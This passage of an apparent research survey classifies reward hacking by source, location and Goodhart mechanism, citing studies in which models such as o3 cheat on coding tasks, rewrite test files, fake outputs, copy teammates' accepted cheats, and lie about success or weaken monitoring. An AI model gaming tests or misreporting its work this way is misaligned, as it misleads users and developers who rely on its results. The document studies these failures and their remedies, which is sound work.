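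A single transcript can show task gaming, but to show that a model exploited a faulty training reward, you also need to know what reward it trained on and what its developers wanted. The post gives the example of a paper that explains specification gaming with cases from training, then demonstrates it with already trained models that cheat at chess. A reader could easily conclude that training had rewarded the cheating, but the paper didn't investigate whether it had.

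The post makes an exception for a model that seeks reward for its own sake. If such a model can work out how training assigns reward, getting undeserved reward is itself cheating on a task, although the model inferred the task instead of reading it in a prompt. The post's author knew of no such model. Rogero describes a July 2026 experiment that makes the possibility less remote. OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading algorithm preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This is evidence that o3 had learned to satisfy graders, but it doesn't establish that o3 sought reward for its own sake.

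### How often models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates new AI models, reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder.

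In METR's tests, o3 planned to cheat on one task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, according to figures that Rogero reprints. When the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the differences could be due to chance. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, reports that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 with an added instruction tailored to the situation.

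A year later, cheating was common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the cheating:

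| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution. A grader outside the model's environment recomputed the answers, and a set of rules checked the model's activity log for exploits, so a run could be both correct and exploitative. The share of exploitative runs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the exploitative runs with visible reasoning, that reasoning included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

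Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The rise for Sonnet could be due to chance, but the pattern across models is good evidence that difficulty increases cheating.

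It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. He cites a third that found the opposite. He also cites an analysis in which Transluce searched coding sessions with real users for cases where models lied about their success or weakened monitoring. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

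### Causes that the older lists leave out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists reasons a reward may be faulty, and the Fudan survey's environment level covers interference with tests. Neither explains why one model exploits a faulty test and another does not.

A model may cheat on a task set in the prompt because training rewarded cheating and made it a habit. METR infers this about o3 because METR's evaluations give the model no reward but probably resemble its training environments. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* responds that this is plausible but isn't the only explanation.

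The best-known comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mostly supervised, cheated 0.6% of the time (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' later training differed in more than one way. He also didn't test the pretrained model that both started from, so reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or supervised training may have taught V3 not to.

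In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a better comparison. They tested four pairs of models in eight settings. In each pair, developers had created the second model by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In one setting, a customer-service bot has to share a link where customers can rate it, and it games the task if it withholds the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones.

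The second model in every pair gamed more than the first, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is consistent with a habit learned on coding problems, but the researchers couldn't see the training data, so they can't say whether training rewarded cheating or only taught a style of reasoning that leads to it. Some of the first models also made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to cheat.

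In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the training themselves, so they could observe the whole process. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the reward depended only on whether a test file reported success. A model could edit both the puzzle and the test file. A separate calculation, which the models never saw, checked the arithmetic.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, before reinforcement learning. Most of them then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

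To test whether the imitation stage mattered because of its cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Three small models started cheating sooner when that share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. The Qwen model that reached 96% almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller one that had learned to cheat without any examples always changed the puzzle's target. The cheating carried over to other coding problems. The experiments show that, in small models, imitation can start a habit of cheating and a faulty reward can strengthen it.

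Cheating can also increase when every training example is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers had GPT-4o-mini write programs under a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every program that cheated, and trained models on the remaining 146 with that prompt removed. GPT-4o then cheated more often. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot before training, cheated less, but still more than it did after the standard training used for comparison.

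The likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the programs. Half of it mentioned a test case, and 20% included a statement that one of the tests was wrong, so the models may have learned to think about the tests even though the final programs were honest. The author agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a good check.

A sound reward might also cause cheating by teaching persistence. A model rewarded for persisting on solvable problems may keep trying when a problem is impossible, and cheat when it has nothing else to try. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this idea speculation, and it still is. The experiment with honest programs doesn't test it, because it used supervised training on the work of a model that a prompt had encouraged to cheat. A direct test would train a model on rewards it can't game and measure its cheating on impossible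 tasks before and after training.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted can also lead a model to cheat, without any training. In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but most did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The models' weights never changed, and the instructions always forbade cheating.

Vaid's results suggest that a teammate's cheat matters both because it supplies a method and because its acceptance looks like permission. When he showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In a separate experiment, he showed single agents no cheat, only a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw neither the sentence nor any teammate's work.

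Removing the permission helped only partly. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before acceptance. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record labeled it as accepted.

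The effect also depended on whether the agents could still see the earlier conversation. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a later problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

These experiments show that imitating other agents can cause agents to cheat, at least on programming problems with a faulty test. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and because the effect depended on who wrote the cheat. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written.

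### Whether task gaming is adversarial Goodhart

In task gaming, the user has the true objective and her tests are the proxy. The mechanism is usually causal, because good work normally produces a good score and the model produces the score some other way. Thaman's six types of exploit mostly fit this description:

| Exploit | What the model does | Goodhart mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Copies answers that it finds near the task | Causal, or none if only the answer matters |
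| Tampering | Changes the code that measures its work | Causal |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips steps and makes up their results | Causal |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow format check | Causal |
| Special-casing | Fits its work to the visible tests | Causal |
| Denial of evaluation | Tries to disrupt the grader | None, because it earned no credit |

It is harder to say whether these failures are also adversarial. As with reward tampering, that depends on whether the model is the designer's instrument or a second party. A user who downloads a finished model didn't train it on her tests, so the model is less clearly her instrument.

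When a user selects programs written by agents according to whether they pass a test, her situation resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, in which an agent acts first and the regulator then selects by a metric the agent knew about. The user only selects, but cheating by the agents changes the set of programs she selects from. Suppose she gives ten agents a problem with a faulty test that no correct program can pass, and keeps any program that passes. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, there is a 52% chance that at least one program passes, and any program she keeps is wrong.

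Telling agents what the regulator will accept can also create a cobra effect. The sentence about visible tests in Vaid's experiment gives agents this information, so it resembles the bounty on cobras.

The main objection, as with models that fool AI judges, is that cheating alone doesn't show that a model has goals of its own. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. This shows that o3 could recognize the conflict when asked, but the plan could still have come from habit. Vaid's agents may have misjudged what the user would allow, which is more a failure of communication than a conflict of goals. Misjudgment explains o3's behavior less well, because o3 kept cheating after it was explicitly asked not to. *EvalSafetyGap* lists evaluation gaming as a candidate for the adversarial category, but warns that the behavior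 alone can't identify the mechanism.

A case may not need goals in the human sense to be adversarial, though. Charles Ofria's digital organisms had none, but their case is adversarial because a selection pressure separate from his test drove them. By that standard, a model that already has a habit of passing tests by any means is a second party with a conflicting tendency, whether or not it has goals. That makes "adversarial, with a causal mechanism" the best label for o3. The label fits Vaid's agents less well because most of them didn't cheat until something in the prompt or the team's record encouraged it, so "causal" alone is safer for them. "Causal" alone also fits the models that learned to cheat without examples in *Countdown-Code*, since they were optimizing the developer's own reward.

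Both labels are useful to someone who writes tests. The causal label is a reason to make the score harder to influence. When Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and restricted what the models could read, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, with almost no change in the success rate. The adversarial label is a reason to expect new exploits even after such fixes. Rogero describes agents that looked for other routes to leaked answers after developers blocked the first one.

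## Sorting by source of error and sorting by mechanism of divergence

When a model rigs a developer's tests, the source of the failure is what was wrong with the tests beforehand, the location is the part of the checking process the model exploited, and the mechanism is the reason a passing score no longer meant a working program. In the gridworld where an agent covers its head with a bucket, the source is a reward that depends on what the agent sees, which was a weakness before training began. The location is the agent's observations, and the mechanism is causal Goodhart.

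Most classifications sort mainly by one of these:

| Classification | Sorts mainly by |
|---|---|
| Six reasons for bad rewards (2016) | Source |
| Specification, robustness and assurance | Source |
| Krakovna and Kumar's four gaps | Source |
| Five causes of specification gaming, from Krakovna and colleagues | Source |
| Lehman and colleagues' bad scores and unknown bugs | Source |
| Pan and colleagues' wrong weights, concepts and scope | Source |
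| Casper and colleagues' steps of training | Source |
| Bad judge or bad rubric | Source |
| Gaming and tampering, including Weng's two types | Location |
| Everitt and colleagues' types of tampering | Location |
| Bugs in the dynamics, the reward calculation or the scoring software | Location |
| The four levels in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | Location |
| Quan and colleagues' six types of behavior | Location |
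| Thaman's six exploits | Location |
| The four Goodhart categories | Mechanism |
| Abahana's labels | None of these, only whether scores rise or fall |

Several of the machine learning classifications mix the two ways of sorting. The 2016 list includes Goodhart's law, which is a mechanism, and the five causes of specification gaming include tampering, which is a location of error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts by "locus of exploitation" but also gives each level its own explanation. For example, it attributes padding and flattery to lost information.

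### One source, two mechanisms

Suppose a reward leaves out some harm H that the designer cares about. Then U = U* + H, because the reward does not subtract the harm.

For the evolved lens over 20 meters thick, U is optical performance and H is the drawback of a thick lens. Among lenses that anyone would build, H varies little, so U ranks them well. The search went far outside that range, to a design where H was enormous. This is extremal Goodhart, and it could also happen to someone who simply picked the best performer from a huge catalogue of finished designs.

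For the cleaning robot that earns a point per mess removed, H is the number of messes it makes. A robot that removes 20 messes earns 20 points. If it first makes 30 more and then removes all 50, it earns 50 points, but U* is still 20. Choosing the human cleaner who removed the most messes would not cause this failure, because cleaners don't normally make messes. The failure appears only when the robot changes H, so it is causal.

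The formula is the same in both cases, but the optimizer reaches a high score in different ways, and the source of the error doesn't determine which. A single reward function can fail in both ways. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach might flood the floor with it (extremal) or pour it down the drain (causal).

The same mechanism can also have different sources. In Africa and Ting's experiment, language models manipulated the metric by inflating their own grades, and the source was the design, which used the grade as the reward. An agent that ran its own code inside Super Mario to give itself a high score would also be manipulating the metric, but the source would be a bug in the game. A designer could fix the first problem by removing the model's control over its grade and the second by patching the game.

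So neither label determines the other, though they may be correlated. For example, bugs might lead to causal failures more often than omissions do, but nobody seems to have counted the cases.

### Eight cases compared

A dagger marks a label that depends on a debatable choice.

| Case | Source | Location | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens is over 20 meters thick | Omission | Reward function | Extremal |
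| Robot makes messes to clean up | Omission | Reward function | Causal |
| Landing force overflows | Bug | Reward function† | Extremal |
| Riverraid plane stalls | Bug† | Environment | Causal |
| Agent covers its head with a bucket | Partial view | Observations | Causal |
| Claw hovers in front of the ball | Partial view | Human feedback† | Causal |
| Model inflates its own grade | Mistaken assumption | Score† | Causal |
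| Digital organisms recognize a test | Mistaken assumption | Test | Adversarial† |

The source and mechanism categories overlap only partly. The mess-making robot is both an omission and causal, the lens is an omission but not causal, and the bucket is causal but not an omission. The same three cases show that "reward function" and "causal" overlap only partly, so the location and mechanism categories do too. None of the labels used in these comparisons has a dagger.

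The relation between source and location is less clear. Every omission is in the reward function, simply because that is what the designer left something out of. Bugs occur in more than one place, but both of the bugs in the table have a dagger:

- The landing force could also belong to the environment, as part of the simulated physics.
- The stalled plane also depended on a faulty reward, which Pan and colleagues filed under wrong concepts.
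- The claw misled the raters by blocking their camera, so "observations" would fit as well as "human feedback".
- Africa and Ting would place the inflated grade in the observation channel.
- The organisms are adversarial only if natural selection counts as a second agent.

All the causal labels also assume that the trained system is the designer's tool and not a second agent.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) has the same difficulty with a simpler division. It separates flawed reward signals, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from loosely constrained environments, which they fix by removing bugs or adding limits. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. For example, either fix would have worked for the stalled plane.

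Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about gaming and tampering. If the state of the environment includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalize every form of it, so any successful tampering is also a flaw in the reward function.

All the cases outside the reward function are causal or adversarial, but one case per location is weak evidence of a rule. Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge is a counterexample to such a rule, because it reads too low in a storm even though nobody tampered with the sensor, which is an extremal failure.

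#### When the agent makes evaluation harder

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) instead distinguishes agents that leave the evaluation as it is from agents that degrade it. In its "Goodhart regime", the agent moves effort from things the evaluator doesn't check to things it does. In its "Campbell regime", named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also produces work that is harder to assess.

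Suppose a teacher grades essays on grammar and doesn't check facts. A student who spends less time on facts and more on grammar is in the Goodhart regime. If he writes such tangled sentences that the teacher misses his grammatical errors, he is in the Campbell regime. He hasn't touched the grade book in either case, so this division doesn't match the one between gaming and tampering. Checking facts too would help in the Goodhart regime, but in the Campbell regime the student could also make the facts harder to check. The paper's claims about the Campbell regime are conjectures.

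The names are confusing next to the four Goodhart categories because Manheim and Garrabrant use "Campbell's law" for a form of adversarial Goodhart in which an agent exploits a metric it knows the regulator will use. The student has his own goals, so both of his strategies are adversarial in their scheme.

### Structure, function and randomness

Mateusz's typology, written up at Convergence Analysis from ideas he credits to his colleague Justin, sorts Goodhart problems by what someone got wrong about a causal diagram. In the basic diagram, I → T → M, the intervention I is what you change, the target T is what you care about, and the measure M is how you observe the target. You can be wrong about which arrows exist, how one variable's value depends on another's, or how the random influences are distributed.

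| Mistake about | Example | Goodhart categories |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Drugs attack plaques that may be only a symptom of Alzheimer's disease | Causal, and regressional as an extra arrow |
| Function | Parents keep small children away from allergens, which makes allergies more likely | Extremal |
| Randomness | Planners underestimate how common very severe accidents are | None |

A second dimension is how the mistake arose. A map of wind speeds may be wrong from the start (a learning failure), become outdated when the climate changes (a transfer failure), or become wrong because its user built windmills (a non-interference failure). Mateusz places adversarial Goodhart on this dimension, as a case where the world has changed between learning and acting.

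This scheme comes closer than the others to joining source and mechanism. The designer's mistake is a source of error, and a non-interference failure is much like causal Goodhart, which is a mechanism. The scheme also separates the two bleach failures. A designer who didn't expect the drain missed part of the structure, while one who expected cleaning to keep increasing with bleach got the function wrong.

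The match with the Goodhart categories is still loose. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim points out that a mistaken causal structure can also lead to regressional or extremal failures if nobody's action changes the structure. Regressional Goodhart also fits awkwardly. Mateusz treats noise as a direct arrow from the intervention to the measure, because in his diagrams nothing can influence a purely random variable. But someone who picks the highest of many readings selects for favorable noise without influencing it. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed errors would fit more naturally under randomness, where the typology puts none of the four categories.

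Writers also disagree about whether every Goodhart problem involves a mistake. Mateusz says they all come from misunderstanding causal relationships. Manheim and Garrabrant say causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding, although Manheim calls it "always a mistake of understanding" in his own post.

Much of this depends on what counts as a failure. Mateusz counts a result as a failure only if it disappoints you and makes you see that you should have acted differently. Manheim and Garrabrant count any case where optimization causes the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. By their standard, a planner can cause a Goodhart failure without making a mistake, for example if she knows that her windmills will slow the wind but builds them because they will still produce enough power.

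The typology also doesn't sort failures by location. It can explain why the designer expected a reward to work, but it doesn't show whether the agent exploited the camera, the feedback or the code.

### Definitions that name neither source nor mechanism

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy omits the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot simply cleans or doesn't clean each room, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner.

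If the proxy omits the bedroom too, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 point under the proxy, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, even though it is worth twice as much under the true reward. The error in both proxies is an omission, but only the second proxy is hackable.

Allowing the robot to act at random makes even the better proxy hackable. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.6 from the proxy that omits only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 from that proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. This is why almost no useful proxy is unhackable when every policy is allowed. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has at least one nontrivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable.

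The paper also acknowledges that its definition is awkwardly symmetric. It counts behavior with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, even though training is very unlikely to find it. Hacking is therefore far from guaranteed when a pair is hackable.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, compares the true reward with a base policy's and also requires that the proxy was reasonable, meaning that it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Training on the exact negative of the true reward therefore isn't reward hacking, because nobody had a reason to trust that proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition and uses it to prove that its own repaired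 rewards aren't hackable.

The correlation also gives a guarantee. If you measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions are from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² is 2.25, the guaranteed gain falls to zero, and a larger χ² with the same proxy gain could leave the true reward below the base policy's.

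In all five of the paper's test settings, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's level. The settings include an extremal failure, the cars that block an on-ramp, and a causal one, a tomato garden with a sprinkler in place of the bucket, so the definition covers failures with different mechanisms.

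However, it leaves out one mechanism. A purely regressional failure caused by independent noise never counts as reward hacking, because the noise can't push the average below its starting point. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* similarly limits its preferred definition of Goodhart's law to failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure.

### Labeling failures after the fact

A scheme that can give every failure a label afterwards may not explain any of them. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, show how much freedom such labels leave. They discuss Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of AI agents working on command-line tasks, often by exploiting the program that checks the result. It has 11 categories of exploit, and they give Goodhart labels to four:

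| Exploit | Their label |
|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Extremal |
| Faked output | Extremal |
| Following the letter of a constraint but not its purpose | Causal |
| Reading the checker's code to find the expected outputs | Adversarial |

These labels are debatable. A hollow program can pass a test without any extreme score, and reading the expected outputs looks causal because it produces a pass without doing the work. Belenky and colleagues call a failure adversarial when an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, but that describes most reward hacking. They classify writing trivial tests to increase coverage as extremal and writing tests that pass without careful development as causal, but one set of useless tests could easily fit both descriptions.

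Karwowski and colleagues put their geometric explanation to a harder test. They used it to derive a rule for when to stop training, and the rule could have failed when they tried it.

The Goodhart categories can make predictions too, if you choose the label before looking. Suppose a developer suspects her reward for writing code. She could take 1,000 programs from the model before training, rank them by reward and have experts check them. If the problem is ordinary noise, the top programs should be the best ones, but not as good as their scores suggest. If it is extremal, quality should rise with the score and then fall near the top. If it is causal, the ranking should look sound, and the trouble should appear only after training. (A sound ranking wouldn't prove this, since an extremal exploit might be too rare to turn up in 1,000 programs.)

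Belenky and colleagues defend the categories on the practical ground that each calls for a different remedy. They suggest recording both the Goodhart category of every exploit and the defect in the checker that allowed it. This is a good idea because developers can use the defect to decide what to repair now and the category to anticipate what else might go wrong.

It is less certain how reliably the mechanism of a failure indicates its remedy. Manheim recommends limiting optimization for regressional and extremal failures, and checking with outsiders before entering unfamiliar situations. He doubts that telling an AI to minimize its impact will prevent causal failures, because the AI would predict its impact with the same mistaken causal model. For example, an AI that thinks birds only eat crops will predict that removing them is harmless, because it doesn't know they also eat pests.

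But in the tomato garden, a causal case, the best penalty in *Correlated Proxies* for straying from the base policy raised the true reward from 2.35 to 9.17. The base policy scored 5.86. An agent can stay close to ordinary behavior without predicting its own impact, which may be why Manheim's objection didn't apply to this remedy.
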